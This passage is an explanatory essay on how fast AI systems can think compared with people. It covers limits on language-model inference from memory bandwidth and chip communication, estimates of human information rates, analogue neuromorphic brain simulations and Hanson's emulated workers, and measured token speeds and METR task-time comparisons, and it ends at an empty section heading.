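These totals are a poor guide to serial speed, because the limit is the same whether a few fast gates share the energy or many slower ones do. In the computer made of ordinary matter, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, a million times as often as a transistor in today's chips. But each bit could change 300,000 times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross ten centimetres. Such a computer would have to do most of its work in parallel, in small regions that rarely exchanged signals, and distance would limit a unified train of thought far more than the switching rate would.

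### Why language models run so far below these limits

To write each token, a processor needs all the weights of an ordinary language model. They don't fit on the processor, so it reads them in from separate memory chips every time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second:

80 gigabytes ÷ 3.3 terabytes per second = 24 milliseconds

A model that filled the memory could therefore write at most 42 tokens a second if each pass produced one token. At two bytes per weight, it would have 40 billion weights. The arithmetic for one token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. An operator can use that idle time to serve hundreds of customers with each reading of the weights, which raises total output but doesn't make any single answer faster.

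Arithmetic has also improved faster than memory. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the speed of one kind of arithmetic on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only 17-fold. The chip makers Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by putting all the memory on the processor chip, but language models soon outgrew that memory and both companies had to add external memory.

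The usual remedy is to divide the weights among several chips, each of which reads only its own share. Steinhardt found that this could increase speed by more than it increased cost. Suppose a chip multiplies a square block of weights by a batch of inputs. If an operator halves both sides of the block and the batch size, the arithmetic falls to an eighth, because it is proportional to the product of all three dimensions. The data the chip has to move falls only to a quarter. If the arithmetic and data movement took equally long before, the job now takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic circuits are busy for half of that time. Each token costs twice as much but arrives four times as fast, and in theory the operator could repeat this.

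Steinhardt pointed out that spending more to run a model faster stops working when fixed delays of one or two microseconds start to matter. The estimate of 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication included about 1.5 microseconds of delay. If the rest is 3 microseconds, doubling the cost cuts that part to 0.75 microseconds and the total from 4.5 to 2.25, so the model runs only twice as fast. Doubling the cost again makes it only a third faster.

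### Epoch AI's model

The delay doesn't stay fixed either, because each exchange of results takes longer with more chips. In its simplest form, with a microsecond for each hop between neighbouring chips, Erdil's model for the research group Epoch AI is:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + size of weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. If each layer needs four exchanges, then by this formula the model could write about 155 tokens a second on eight H100s and about 235 on 26, but only about 160 on 104. Speed is highest with 26 H100s, so even a customer who doesn't care about cost would have no reason to use more.

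With the best number of chips, and for models large enough to need many, the formula simplifies to:

time per token ≈ 3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × hop time)^(2/3) × (size of weights ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

Token speed therefore rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth only doubles it. Making the hops eight times shorter would quadruple it. Larger models tend to have more layers, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of their size. Once Erdil allows for that, token speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model 100 times as large writes a tenth as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. Their best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token, which many newer ones don't.

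Better memory alone won't bring a dramatic speed-up. By Ma and Patterson's figures, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips have about four times the memory bandwidth of the H100. Under the cube-root rule, that makes token generation only 1.6 times as fast.

Exchanges between chips have improved more. Erdil's full model used Nvidia's timing data, which give about 15 microseconds for an exchange among eight H100s in one server. In tests for *flash-comm* (2026), eight newer B300 chips exchanged a kilobyte in 3.3 microseconds. Light crosses a metre in a thousandth of that time, so nearly all the delay comes from hardware and software, not distance. Splitting a model among chips in the standard way requires two exchanges per layer, according to *SiFAR* (2026). At 3.3 microseconds each, the exchanges in a model with 80 layers would take just over half a millisecond per token. That would limit the model to about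 1,900 forward passes a second, even if reading and arithmetic took no time.

### What existing technology could reach

*LIMINAL* (2025) estimates how fast language models could run on current, upcoming and hypothetical hardware. Its estimates differed from measured speeds on real machines by an average of 7.6 per cent. It concludes that current and upcoming technology can sustain 1,000 to 2,500 tokens a second on leading models, and that reaching 10,000 would require changes to the models as well as the hardware.

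A talk about the same work is bolder. Karu Sankaralingam of Nvidia, in *Serving Intelligence*, said that established technology could easily reach 5,000 tokens a second for each user. The talk gives these speeds for well-tuned systems with the H100's generation of memory:

| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens per second, 8 chips | Tokens per second, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 80 | 780 |
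| Llama 3 70B | 68 billion | 381 | 2,100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21 billion | 863 | 1,900 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 |

Only GPT-OSS-120B, which uses few of its weights for each token, reaches 5,000. Using sixteen times as many chips makes Llama 3 405B almost ten times faster but GPT-OSS-120B less than twice as fast. GPT-OSS-120B gains less because the chips read so few weights for each token that exchanging data already takes up much of the time.

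The 2,100 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B is nine times the maximum from Erdil's simple formula. Part of the difference arises because the talk assumes one byte per weight instead of two, but most of it comes from the time allowed for exchanges between chips. The talk's figure leaves only about 2 microseconds per exchange among 128 chips, while Erdil's formula gives 20. Eight B300s take 3.3 microseconds, so 2 microseconds among 128 chips would be a considerable engineering achievement. The higher figures are best read as an engineering target that no physical law rules out.

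More memory bandwidth would help up to a point. In *LIMINAL*, doubling or quadrupling it brings large gains, after which exchanges between chips take up most of the time. One way to get more bandwidth is to stack memory directly on top of the processor, but Ma and Patterson warn that a stack has less surface and is harder to cool. They suggest running the processor at a lower clock speed. This would slow it little because it spends most of its time waiting for data, and the extra bandwidth could still let the machine write faster overall.

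The highest speeds also waste a lot of energy. *LIMINAL* calculates that if Llama 3 70B slowed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second, the system could serve many more users at once and produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. An operator therefore has good reason to run slightly below the maximum speed, but not far below it.

To go beyond 10,000 tokens a second, designers would have to reduce the work that hardware must do in sequence. Sankaralingam says reaching 50,000 to 100,000 would require new algorithms, as well as chips that synchronise faster and fetch data in advance. Some candidate methods already exist. Erdil describes a design that runs two parts of each layer in parallel, which can halve the number of exchanges. Diffusion models, which Ma and Patterson discuss, draft all the tokens at once and then refine them over several rounds. This requires more arithmetic, but present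 chips have spare capacity for it.

### Gwern's routes to lower latency

Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a task that a model on a Cerebras machine finished in 1.5 seconds and lists ten ways to cut delays further. Four would run much the same computation on faster hardware. Engineers could raise the clock speed and cool the chips more aggressively, design chips only for language models, wire one model's weights permanently into a chip, or compute with light. Gwern quotes the programmer John Carmack, who imagined a tightly packed supercomputer giving off a gigawatt of heat in a swimming pool of coolant.

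Two more routes would shrink the network. One would remove or merge layers and store the weights less precisely. The other would retrain the whole model into a network of logic gates without layers. The other four routes would shorten the work. A programming language designed for AI could express a whole program in a few tokens. A model could reason more tersely, or learn to do in a few forward passes what it used to write out at length. It could also stop early when a problem is easy, try several short lines of reasoning in parallel, or prepare replies to a user's likely answers in advance.

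Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all this together cut the 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds, a factor of 150. This is a guess, with no estimate for any single route, and the gains don't simply multiply. For example, a model that has stopped writing out its reasoning gains nothing from writing it more tersely. The routes that shrink the network or shorten the work also don't raise the speed-up factor in the strict sense, because the system does less thinking rather than the same thinking faster. That distinction would hardly matter to the person who asked for the program. The finished program would take 67 milliseconds to reach someone on the other side of the world, nearly seven times as long as the model took to write it.

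## Measurements of human thinking speed and of simulated brains

Calculating a speed-up factor requires a human speed to divide by. The comparisons so far have mostly used the firing rate of neurons, which is the speed of individual cells rather than of a whole person. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the speed of whole people, using laboratory studies, gaming records and memory contests from most of the past century. It estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

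### How the estimate works

In information theory, a choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, a choice among four carries two, and a choice among about a thousand carries ten. Ten bits a second therefore means picking one of roughly a thousand possible actions every second. Only differences that matter to the task count, so a typist who blinks or hits a key harder than usual adds no information.

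A very good typist copies out 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters to a word, that gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English text carries only about one bit of information per character on average, because it is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. If a typist were equally likely to press any of 32 keys, each keystroke would carry five bits. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

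A typist's fingers might limit their speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate taking in information from acting on it. In 2023 Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent looking at the cube beforehand. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so Cherry took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. The solving took about 7.3 seconds, but if hands were the bottleneck, it should have taken far longer than the looking. In "speed cards", contestants look through a shuffled pack and recall its order at least five minutes later. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record holder looked through it in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second.

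Most of the other activities they cover fall within a factor of five of the headline figure:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights up | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
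| Speaking, averaged over 17 languages | 39 |

A more recent paper, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, found 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for people pointing with a mouse, which is consistent with the earlier measurements.

The figure of a billion bits a second comes from the eye. Each colour-sensitive cell can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has six million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve passes on at most 100 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister can't explain why a person's output is so much smaller than this sensory input, and they call the ratio between the two possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science.

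### Disputes over the figure

The rate for speech, 39 bits a second, is almost four times Zheng and Meister's headline figure of 10. They argue that the speech rate still includes much of the redundancy of language, because listeners can partly predict each word from what came before. Their rule of one bit per character gives 13 bits a second for someone speaking at 160 words a minute. They consider most of their estimates accurate to within a factor of two, which is close enough because the discrepancy they are trying to explain is a factor of a hundred million.

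A deeper objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what a brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks and memories, though, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied to the estimate in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 with *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites their reply as an example of how badly some people have reacted to the estimate.

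Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* estimates how much information the body's movements involve. It assumes that each of 14 groups of joints can take ten positions, recorded ten times a second. Each recorded position carries about 3.3 bits, so describing posture takes about 465 bits a second. This is an upper limit for a description this coarse, because it treats every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Angle runs a company that makes high-capacity brain implants, which would be harder to sell if people needed only 10 bits a second. Even so, catching yourself on a wet floor seems to require more than ten yes-or-no decisions.

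*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) gives a much higher figure for what people see. It assumes that a person can tell apart about 15 moments a second and allots 200,000 bits to each, which makes three million bits a second. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of seeing rich detail everywhere is an illusion. Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of where the eye points, and people don't notice because they can always look at whatever interests them. They make a similar argument about an artist famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter ride. Even if the artist drew a thousand buildings correctly, each in one of a thousand styles, that would be 10,000 bits from a 45-minute flight, or about 4 bits a second.

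Much of this is a disagreement about what to count. Ten bits per second is a fairly good estimate, to within a factor of four or five, of the rate at which people make deliberate choices and memorise things. It isn't the rate at which the brain processes information, and Zheng and Meister don't claim that it is.

### Why output is a poor measure of thought

A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits, or about 0.004 bits a second. By that measure, the player is thinking 2,400 times more slowly than someone copying a manuscript. Angle gives a better example, in which Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a one-bit decision.

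The bit rate of human behaviour leaves out the work the brain does before and after each choice. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, illustrates the work after a choice with the Rubik's Cube. A skilled solver makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn, and each turn then needs finger placement, grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, none of which adds to the bit count. As for the work before a choice, a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons. Estimates of the brain's total processing differ widely, partly because, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), there is no agreed definition of an operation.

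People may think much faster than they can speak or type, and a direct connection to the brain might reveal it. Elon Musk's company Neuralink builds brain implants partly on that theory. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would do just as well. Jiang considers the speed of any hidden stream of thought an open question. Existing implants can't settle it because they are still slower than hands. One that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and one that decodes attempted speech produces 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed.

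The part of Zheng and Meister's argument most relevant to digital minds is that deliberate thought seems to go one step at a time, whereas the eye and the first visual areas of the brain process thousands of patches of a scene at once. People given two tasks together have to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, the discrepancy wouldn't be as big. Nobody knows why they can't. A digital mind without this restriction would process more information per second, even if each of its thoughts took as long as a person's.

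A speed-up factor is therefore easy to get wrong. A typical American home downloads 262 million bits a second, which is 26 million times the human figure of 10 bits a second, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster a machine could think, because downloading data isn't thinking. Dividing the billion bits a second from the senses by 10 doesn't give a valid speed-up factor either, because the billion is the combined output of millions of cells working in parallel.

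At Erdil's early-2024 rate of 50 tokens a second, and at one bit per character, a language model produces roughly 190 bits a second, which is 19 times the typist's rate and 14 times the speaker's. Dividing 190 by the 39 bits a second quoted for speech would wrongly give a factor of only five, because the 39 includes redundancy that the one-bit-per-character figure excludes. None of these ratios would apply to a problem that the model solves in 10,000 words and a person solves in ten.

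Zheng and Meister expect roads to be rebuilt one day for machines "with cognition at kilobits/s", at least a hundred times the human rate. They base this on computing power doubling every two years. Such growth is a reason to expect more throughput, but it doesn't show that a machine will reach any particular decision sooner.

### Analogue circuits that outrun neurons

A brain emulation would avoid most of these problems. If it really does the same thinking as the brain it copies, its speed-up factor needs no unit of thought:

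speed-up factor = biological time simulated ÷ wall-clock time

Engineers have built artificial neurons that run about 10,000 times faster than real ones. The work began in the 2000s with the European project FACETS and continued in its successor, BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University. An early chip, Spikey, led to BrainScaleS-1, which puts the circuits on a whole silicon wafer 20 centimetres across instead of cutting the wafer into separate chips. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes an installation with 20 wafer modules.

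An ordinary computer simulates a neuron by calculating its voltage at one instant, then the next, and so on. In BrainScaleS, each neuron is instead an analogue circuit in which a real voltage rises as signals arrive and leaks away between them, following much the same equations as the voltage of a living cell. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the engineers chose a type of circuit with relatively large currents because it is more precise. Large currents fill and empty the small capacitors very quickly, so the circuits' speed is partly a by-product of that choice, and they can't be slowed to the pace of biology. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) accordingly notes that controlling robots or reading live sensors is not the system's main purpose.

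Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex on one wafer. The circuits simulated more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes, a speed-up of about 10,000. This happens to be the factor that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed for digital minds. The experiment shows that silicon can imitate a simple neuron at that rate, but it shows much less about minds, for several reasons evident in the experiment itself.

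The original model, with 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, was too big for the wafer, so Schmidt and colleagues cut it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses. In principle, a wafer holds about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses, but giving a neuron thousands of inputs means joining several neuron circuits together, and the wiring can't make every connection that a model needs. The neurons were also simple threshold units, and their synapses never changed, so the network learned nothing during its year of activity.

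Moving data on and off the wafer was also slow. Loading the network took about a minute. After that, the wafer simulated ten seconds of biological time in a millisecond, but changing the inputs, updating the weights and collecting the results brought the total to about ten seconds. Short runs therefore took roughly as long as the biological activity they simulated, even though the wafer itself ran 10,000 times faster. In one experiment the researchers recorded only 30 of the neurons, because the connections off the wafer couldn't carry every neuron's spikes at high firing rates.

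The successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs only 1,000 times faster than biology, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). BrainScaleS-2 adds small processors that can reprogram the chip during a run, such as by changing its synapses according to a learning rule. The lower speed gives those processors ten times as long to do their work for each second of biological time.

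### Digital simulations of the same patch

Digital machines can run the patch of cortex at full size, and some of them beat real time. One system, neuroAIx, reached 20 times the speed of biology. Schmidt and colleagues compare several systems by synaptic events, the signals that arrive at synapses, and those figures also give approximate speeds for the others:

| System | Neurons in the model | Speed relative to biology | Synaptic events per second |
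|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 (analogue) | 7,712 | 10,000 | 162 billion |
| neuroAIx | about 80,000 | 20 | 19 billion |
| CsNN, on an IBM research machine | about 80,000 | 4 | 3.8 billion |
| NEST, on ordinary processors | about 80,000 | 2 | 1.8 billion |
| SpiNNaker | about 80,000 | 1 | 0.9 billion |

BrainScaleS-1 runs its simulation 500 times faster than neuroAIx, but it handles only about eight and a half times as many synaptic events per second. The rest of its speed advantage comes from simulating a much smaller network. In fairness to BrainScaleS-1, its wafer uses manufacturing technology from 1999, while neuroAIx uses technology from 2010.

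Some digital chips are designed for size or efficiency rather than speed. Intel's Loihi, described in *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020), simulates 130,000 neurons in real time.

### What happens as simulations grow

On digital machines, the speed-up shrinks as the simulated network grows, until the simulation runs slower than real time. Schmidt and colleagues explain that a small simulation can run only as fast as its longest chain of dependent calculations allows, while a large one is limited by the time it takes to pass spikes between processors. Language models spread over many chips face the same two limits. Adding detail, such as neuron branches that process signals separately or synapses that change with experience, slows a simulation further and can make the arithmetic itself the bottleneck.

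The biggest brain simulations run much slower than real time. In 2013 researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute and Germany's Jülich research centre simulated 1.73 billion simple neurons on the K supercomputer. One second of brain activity took 40 minutes to compute, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. In 2025 a team including researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle used a newer Japanese supercomputer, Fugaku, to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. These neurons had realistic branches, and each second of activity took about half a minute to compute. Hardware improved a great deal between the two simulations, and they differ in both size and detail, so comparing them doesn't show how much size and detail each contribute to the slowness.

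Analogue circuits, by contrast, run at the same speed however many there are, so a bigger network needs more wafers but not more time. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which at 43 million per wafer would take about 2.3 million wafers. At up to 2 kilowatts each, they would use as much as 4.7 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear reactors. To run at 10,000 times the brain's speed, the wafers would also have to exchange signals with delays 10,000 times shorter than the brain's, which would limit the whole machine to about 30 metres across. Fitting the bare wafers into that space would take a hundred floors, each less than 30 centimetres high. Modern manufacturing would shrink all this considerably. But Schmidt and colleagues report the constant speed only for networks that fit on one wafer, and nobody has shown it for a network the size of a brain.

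In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, demonstrated a simulation of a fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, based on a map of a real fly's wiring. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how the simulation made a simulated body walk, turn and groom its antennae. It has about as many neurons as a network that Loihi can run in real time. But the simulated fly can't form memories, because its synapses don't change. A wiring diagram doesn't include the rules for how synapses change, and running the simulation on faster hardware won't add them.

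### Hanson's emulated workers

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to work out what fast emulations would mean for an economy. Hanson assumes that people will eventually emulate human brains, perhaps within a century, and that most work will then pass to "ems", largely copies of a few hundred very able people. In his scenario, a typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human, though some run much faster or slower.

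Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, up to around a million times human speed, and more steeply after that. If so, an employer could run an em at 1,000 times human speed and get a year's work done in about nine hours, for the same price as a year's work at human speed.

BrainScaleS gives this some support, since its neurons already run at 1,000 to 10,000 times the speed of biological ones, on old technology. But these analogue circuits don't allow Hanson's choice of speeds. Their components fix the speed, and each neuron needs its own physical circuits, so an em that slowed down to save money couldn't easily share the hardware with others. Digital machines can share hardware, but on present evidence their cost isn't proportional to speed, because they spend time passing spikes around.

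The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku would have to run about 30,000 times faster to match the speed of a typical em, and it has roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Hanson is describing a mature industry with purpose-built hardware, which research simulations don't have, so this gap doesn't refute him. But no working emulation of a person exists at any speed, so his thousandfold figure rests on the physics of circuits and on economic reasoning.

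An em would also need a fast body, real or simulated. Jiang points out that brain rhythms have kept similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, possibly because muscles work at much the same speed in all of them and the brain has to match their timing. A human brain running at 1,000 times its natural speed in an ordinary robot would wait more than three subjective minutes for an arm movement that takes a fifth of a second. In Hanson's scenario, most ems avoid this delay by doing office work in virtual reality, where the simulated body can run as fast as the brain.

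## Measured speeds of today's AI models and agents

Anyone can time a language model, which isn't yet possible with an emulated person. The usual measure is output speed, the number of tokens per second that one user receives once the model starts writing.

### Tokens per second

In May 2026 the chip maker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens a second (VentureBeat, 2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis confirmed the speed, which was 6.7 times that of the fastest GPU-based service for the same model and 23 times the median. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cerebras spreads the model across about 20 machines, each with a single chip the size of a dinner plate that holds its share of the weights in its own memory.

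Much smaller models can run much faster. In February 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, tried a chip from the Canadian start-up Taalas. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas reached this speed by building the weights permanently into the chip, one of the methods on Gwern's list. Replacing the model, which dates from July 2024, with a better one therefore requires a new chip.

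OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in the same month and also runs on Cerebras machines. It produced 1,000 tokens a second at release and, nine days later, more than 1,200. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the slower GPT-5.3-Codex drew a much better pelican.

That August, OpenAI offered similar speed without switching to a smaller model. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), an announcement by the hardware supplier Cerebras, reports that OpenAI's Ultrafast tier runs GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, at up to 750 tokens a second. Only selected customers could use the tier at first.

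Diffusion models, which draft many tokens at once, are also fast on ordinary chips. One of them, Mercury 2, was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July 2026, at 939 tokens a second, compared with 436 for the runner-up.

The leading models of November 2026 are far slower in their standard form:

| Model | Weights | Date | Tokens per second |
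|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, built into a chip | 8 billion | February 2026 | 17,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | not published | February 2026 | 1,000, later 1,200 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | May 2026 | 981 |
| Mercury 2 | not published | July 2026 | 939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | not published | August 2026 | up to 750 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | not published | November 2026 | 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not published | November 2026 | 103 |
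| Gemini 4 Carbon | not published | November 2026 | 57 |

Standard speeds have not risen much since early 2024, when Erdil put a leading model at about 50 tokens a second. Record speeds for large models have not risen much either. Cerebras ran a model with 70 billion weights at 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024, according to Willison's blog. The models that can run at roughly this speed have since grown larger, reaching 123 billion weights in February 2025, 480 billion that August and a trillion in May 2026.

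In human terms, Kimi K2.6's speed on Cerebras is:

981 tokens per second × 0.75 words per token × 60 seconds ≈ 44,000 words per minute

People talk at around 150 words a minute, so the model writes nearly 300 times as fast as a person speaks. Claude Fable 5.2 at its standard speed writes about 30 times as fast.

### How long a finished answer takes

Neither ratio measures how much faster a model thinks than a person, because the two don't use the same number of words to do the same thinking. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they reply, and they may use thousands of tokens on a step that a person grasps at a glance. The time to a finished answer is therefore a better measure than writing speed.

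In the Cerebras test, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K2.6 a programming request of 10,000 tokens and timed it until it had finished a 500-token reply, which took 5.6 seconds. Writing 500 tokens takes half a second at Cerebras's speed, so the model spent the other five seconds reading the request and reasoning. The same job took 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service.

How a person would compare depends on whether they have already read the request, which was about 7,500 words long. A very good typist needs about three minutes to type 500 tokens' worth of words, so Moonshot's service was barely faster than a typist who already knew the request, while Cerebras was 33 times faster. Someone new to the request would need another 25 minutes to read it at 300 words a minute. Moonshot's service was ten times faster than that person and Cerebras about 300 times faster, even if the person needed no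 time to think.

Reasoning can also cancel out the speed advantage. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting takes 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer. At 103 tokens a second, it could write nearly 24,000 tokens, or about 18,000 words, in that time. A person who knows the answer can usually start giving it within a second or two. Users can choose a lower effort setting for easy questions, but the model's best test scores come from the highest one.

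Artificial Analysis also measures how long models take over the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. The figures for the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The last column multiplies time by speed to estimate how much each model writes per task:

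| Model and effort setting | Index score | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Tokens per task (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | 103 | 44 | 270,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | 110 | 21 | 140,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 57 | 36 | 120,000 |

Fable 5.2 and Neon write at almost the same speed, but Fable 5.2 takes twice as long because it writes twice as much. Neon writes nearly twice as fast as Carbon but takes only about 40 per cent less time, since it uses more tokens. The index doesn't include human times. A person couldn't write 270,000 tokens in 44 minutes but wouldn't need to write that many to do the same work.

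Using fewer tokens can therefore save as much time as faster hardware. On programming tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored slightly higher. At equal token speeds, that alone would make it three times as fast. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the second-highest score on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives no output speed for GPT-6.2 Astra, but reports that, apart from Fable 5.2, every model that no rival beats on both score and token use is OpenAI's.

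Ultrafast provides a rare before-and-after comparison of one model at two speeds. The Chinese technology outlet behind 机器之心's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026) put the standard service at about 53 tokens a second, so Ultrafast's 750 is a 14-fold increase. On GDP-Val, a set of tasks based on paid office work, the model finished only 5.6 times sooner. A simple model can explain the difference. Suppose a share *f* of the original time went on things that faster writing doesn't help, such as running programs or opening files:

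1 ÷ 5.6 = *f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ 14

This gives *f* ≈ 0.115, so delays that took up less than an eighth of the original time would explain the whole shortfall. After the speed-up, the same delays would take up nearly two thirds of the remaining time. With these delays, even infinitely fast writing would make the work only about nine times faster. The true value of *f* may be smaller, because 750 tokens a second is a maximum and the average was probably lower.

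Cerebras also compared Ultrafast with Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that mostly need doctoral-level knowledge. Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or one question every 16 seconds. Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, or one every 113 seconds, and was about equally accurate. Cerebras says Ultrafast writes tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5, but it finished the exam in a seventh of the time. These comparisons come from the companies selling the service, which had every reason to choose tests that suited it, yet they still show a much smaller gain in finished work than in token speed.

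### Agents compared with skilled workers

For longer jobs, the best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that it also gives to AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools so it can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. The professionals must work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the FAQ for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR states that agents are typically "several times faster" than people on tasks the agents complete successfully.

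This is partly because agents type faster, but METR attributes much of the difference to their taking fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person would write a bit, run it and fix it, and they have fewer things to look up. Like Gwern's ways of shortening the work, taking fewer actions isn't strictly a higher speed-up factor. It is closer to an expert's advantage over a beginner, and a person who had memorised as much could skip some of the same steps.

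"Several times" is vague, and METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend heavily on who runs the model and how the agent is set up. The comparison probably overstates the agents' speed advantage somewhat, because METR's workers start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would. METR thinks somebody who already knew the project would often be quicker.

The comparison also leaves out tasks that the agents fail. Suppose an agent takes one hour on a task that takes a person five, but succeeds only half the time. If each attempt were like a fresh coin toss and failures could be spotted at once, the agent would need two hours on average, still less than the person. But METR finds that attempts are not much like coin tosses. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, some of the time on another third,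 and never on the rest, where faster attempts would not help.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, does not measure a model's speed, although its unit is hours. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

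In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This means the best of them had about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. The model itself may take less time, and an agent five times faster than the person would need a little over five hours. Doubling a model's token speed alone would leave its horizon about the same, but reducing its mistakes would lengthen the horizon even if the model became slower.

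A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem. Serial speed matters most for such tasks because they must be done largely in sequence, but the horizon measures only whether the model finishes them, not how quickly.

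### Where people are still faster

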